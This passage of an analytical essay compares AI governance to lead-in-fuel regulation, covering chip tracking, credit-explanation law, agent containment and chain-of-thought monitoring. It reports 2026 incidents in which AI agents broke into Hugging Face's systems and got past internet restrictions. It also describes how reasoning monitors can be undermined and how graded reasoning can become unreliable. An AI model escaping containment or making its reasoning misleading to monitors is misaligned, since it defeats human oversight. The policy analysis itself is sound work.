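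The June version leaves other gaps. It does not direct the department to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, order physical changes to hardware, or demand anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. The original Senate bill went further by having officials study ways to modify how chips function, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The article objects that even location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. By narrowing the bill to meet such concerns, lawmakers also made it less useful for controlling how people use computing power.

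A chip's location is also a poor guide to who benefits from it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of buying the chips. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this practice on November 16, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The rule comes closer to controlling training, because it concerns access to clusters large enough to train advanced models. But it targets Chinese customers, so an American company could use the same cluster for an equally dangerous project.

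Nvidia has started to introduce tracking without waiting for Congress to require it. On November 30, it said it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a read-only program on each server collects operating data and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the system can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

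Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. In December 2026, officials therefore had a growing tracking system that could not enforce a limit on training.

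### Lenders' duty to explain a refusal

An American lender that refuses a credit application must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements the act. The requirement is meant to expose discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their chances. It also appears to rule out a model so opaque that the lender cannot tell why it rejected someone.

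With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons with simple arithmetic. The official commentary on Regulation B describes one acceptable method, in which the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed. The figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
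|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Debt compared with income | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The lender would give payment history as the main reason and debt as the second. A complex machine-learning model doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each fact about a person. The effect of a person's debt may depend on dozens of other facts, and the lender may not be able to see how the model combined them.

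The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law against many lenders, issued a circular in 2022 on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The bureau said that a lender could not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons for denying credit by claiming that its technology was too complicated to understand. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and regulation, which still imposed it in December 2026.

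Lenders can still use an opaque model if they add a second program to explain it. This program might change one fact about the applicant at a time, rerun the model and measure how much the score moves. The resulting explanations are estimates, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The 2022 circular warned that lenders must be able to validate these estimates, which may be impossible for some models. The law therefore excludes only models that a lender cannot explain accurately enough, a much smaller group than all opaque models.

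Failure is also harder to detect than in a car. An inspector can measure exhaust in minutes, but an applicant who receives a plausible reason cannot easily tell whether it was the real one. To find out, a regulator would have to examine the model and many past decisions.

Lenders have a good substitute for opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper on high-stakes decisions that simple, interpretable models often predict about as well when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as income and past payments. Much of consumer lending relies on such data, so the duty to give reasons for refusing credit may well have kept some lenders with simpler models. That duty would do little about more general AI risks, because a bank can use an opaque language model for customer service or programming without refusing anyone credit.

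### Containment after the agent incidents of 2026

AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and command lines. Developers try to contain them during training and testing, for instance by cutting off their internet access. Any company that runs untrusted software has an ordinary security reason to do this. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which made the failure of containment a practical problem for OpenAI.

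The incidents slowed training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got past an internet access restriction on September 20, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause covering OpenAI's most capable models.

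Here the hazard did stop the device from working, since an agent that leaves its permitted area has by definition defeated containment. The developer can discover this from network records, but can respond by strengthening the containment instead of changing the agent. That is usually easier because it leaves the training method alone. OpenAI told the Associated Press in September that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which suggests this approach.

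There is less evidence that containment reshaped training. Anthropic's pause changed which tasks its models practiced, at least for some weeks. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report. That decision concerned the agent's behavior, not just its surroundings, but it was a direct judgment about safety and did not follow from a rule that existed for another reason.

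The pauses were company decisions, and federal legislation was still pending at the start of December. Lau and colleagues describe plans to revise the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wanted the government to be able to stop the deployment of models that posed a catastrophic risk. These proposals resemble the EPA's health limits on lead more than its order to stock unleaded fuel, because they address the hazard itself.

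### Monitoring that needs readable reasoning

The closest parallel to the converter is a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can check this text for signs that the model is about to do something it should not. The monitor is useful only if the text is readable and accurately reflects at least part of how the model reached its decision.

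*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. It recommended that developers measure how well monitors can use each model's reasoning, and consider the result when deciding how to train the model and whether to deploy it. The paper did not mention converters, but the logic is similar, because a developer that wants to keep the monitor must avoid training methods that would make it useless.

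One such method scores the reasoning itself. A model trained this way may learn to write whatever earns a good score, which would make the text less reliable as evidence. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the automated graders it uses in training do not see the chain of thought. This limit on training protects a monitoring tool, much as the EPA's limit on trace lead protected the catalyst.

OpenAI also said that month that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. If the rule on graders covered all of Astra's training, removing that one source of damage was not enough to preserve monitorability. Refiners had a simpler problem because they knew which few contaminants to keep out of the fuel.

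The announcement shows that developers can detect a decline, at least in their own tests, but OpenAI released Astra that month anyway. A carmaker in 1981 could not legally sell a car that failed the exhaust limits, whereas a developer could accept a less effective monitor to get a better model. Chain-of-thought monitoring was still mainly a company practice in December 2026, and no federal law made a model's release depend on it.

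Developers read a model's chain of thought largely to find dangerous or dishonest behavior, so this example's purpose is already related to AI risk. The example is technically similar to the catalytic converter, but converters were required for a separate reason, to reduce pollutants other than lead. A different kind of law might supply a separate reason for readable reasoning. For example, a financial regulator concerned only with fraud and disputed payments could require every AI agent that moves customers' money to keep a readable and accurate record of why it made each transfer. If models with unreadable reasoning could not produce such a record, developers would have a commercial reason to avoid them.

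If such a law required only a readable explanation, a developer could have the model write one after the transfer without changing how the model reasoned. Explanation software gives lenders the same loophole. To have the same effect as the converter requirement, the law would need an accuracy test that an explanation written afterwards could not easily pass.

### The case for using such requirements

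An indirect control can begin before people agree about the danger. In 1973, the EPA could act to protect catalytic converters while the health evidence on lead was still disputed. People disagree even more about how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm, but they may more easily agree that smuggled chips defeat export controls, or that a bank should know why it refused a loan.

Supporters of chip tracking already argue for it on grounds other than AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, campaigns for the Chip Security Act by arguing that it would make America more competitive. It says location checks would let American companies safely sell more chips. Without them, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which sends customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. A lawmaker could accept this argument without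 thinking that advanced AI is dangerous.

This example also shows a drawback of relying on requirements adopted for other reasons. If location checks lead officials to approve more exports, more computing power will be available abroad, which may increase AI risk even though that computing power is easier to monitor. Unleaded gasoline involved no comparable trade-off, since selling more of it in place of leaded fuel reduced lead emissions.

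A firm requirement can also show what an industry is able to do. In 1970, Ford told Congress that the proposed exhaust cuts "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Ford kept producing cars after that date, but the EPA had first relaxed the 1975 limits. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

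Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that company representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Its decision two weeks later to require tracking software makes the account more believable, although it may still be possible to make such software report a false location.

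Third Bit finds a similar pattern with seat belts and airbags, which carmakers at first resisted as premature. These examples are a reason to examine claims of impossibility closely, but they are weaker evidence that any particular AI requirement will work, because people tend to remember the claims that proved wrong.

Once companies have paid to comply with a rule, some may want to keep it. Large refiners that had invested in unleaded gasoline opposed repealing the lead limits in 1982. A chipmaker with a working tracking system might likewise prefer a law that made competitors build one. A register of chips, or staff trained to audit AI systems, would also make it easier to introduce a later rule aimed directly at dangerous AI training.

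### Where the comparison with lead breaks down

The most serious difficulty is that developers cannot remove dangerous behavior from an AI model and substitute something else, as refiners did with lead. Lead was a separate substance that refineries added at a known point, and gasoline without it still powered a car. An AI model's ability to break into a computer comes largely from the same knowledge of software that makes it useful for finding and repairing faults.

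Some hazards are easier to separate than this. A developer can withhold internet access from an agent, omit certain material from its training data, or choose a design that reasons in readable text. The converter example therefore applies better to particular tools and design choices than to a model's general abilities or intentions. Even then, a substitute may be expensive. If models that reasoned in unreadable form became much more capable, giving them up would cost a company far more than the few cents a gallon it cost to replace lead.

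Developers may also change the technology or standard that creates the requirement. Attempts to make a lead-tolerant catalyst failed because of chemistry, but no comparable law of nature prevents developers from replacing a monitoring program or revising a standard for explanations. If a new model cannot work with the old monitor, its developer can write another, rely on a different kind of evidence, or persuade a regulator to accept a weaker test. Some of these changes would be improvements, such as a monitor that worked without readable reasoning, but developers would then no longer have to keep a model's reasoning readable for the monitor to work.

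A car sold in 1975 needed unleaded gasoline for as long as it ran, so each new model year added lasting demand for the safer fuel. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, and a method that suits one model's monitor may not suit the next, so regulators would have to keep testing whether the conflict still existed. Fast replacement could also bring a new requirement to most users quickly, without the long wait for old cars to wear out.

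Chips are more like cars, because owners keep them for years. Under the June text, the tracking requirement would apply when someone exported a chip or transferred it abroad, so it might not cover a chip that is already in a foreign data center and never moves. Nvidia's software can reach some of these older chips. Rehman calculates that improved security mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes, by which time developers would have released many generations of models.

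Finally, a borrowed control depends on the rule it comes from. Officials enforcing export law have no duty to preserve a tracking system for the sake of AI safety. The June version would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis, but would not have to consider whether anyone was using the register to watch for dangerous training.

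Trade policy can also change abruptly. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A year later, Congress was preparing to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If a future government settled its technology dispute with China, it might drop location checks even if AI had become more dangerous.

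A control that depends on an unrelated requirement can lapse without any political change. The provision protecting catalytic converters could no longer keep the fuel additive MMT off the market once its manufacturer had satisfied the EPA that MMT would not harm them. A rule that excluded opaque AI models only because lenders could not explain them would have the same weakness. Once someone developed an acceptable explanation method, lenders could use those models, whatever other risks they carried.
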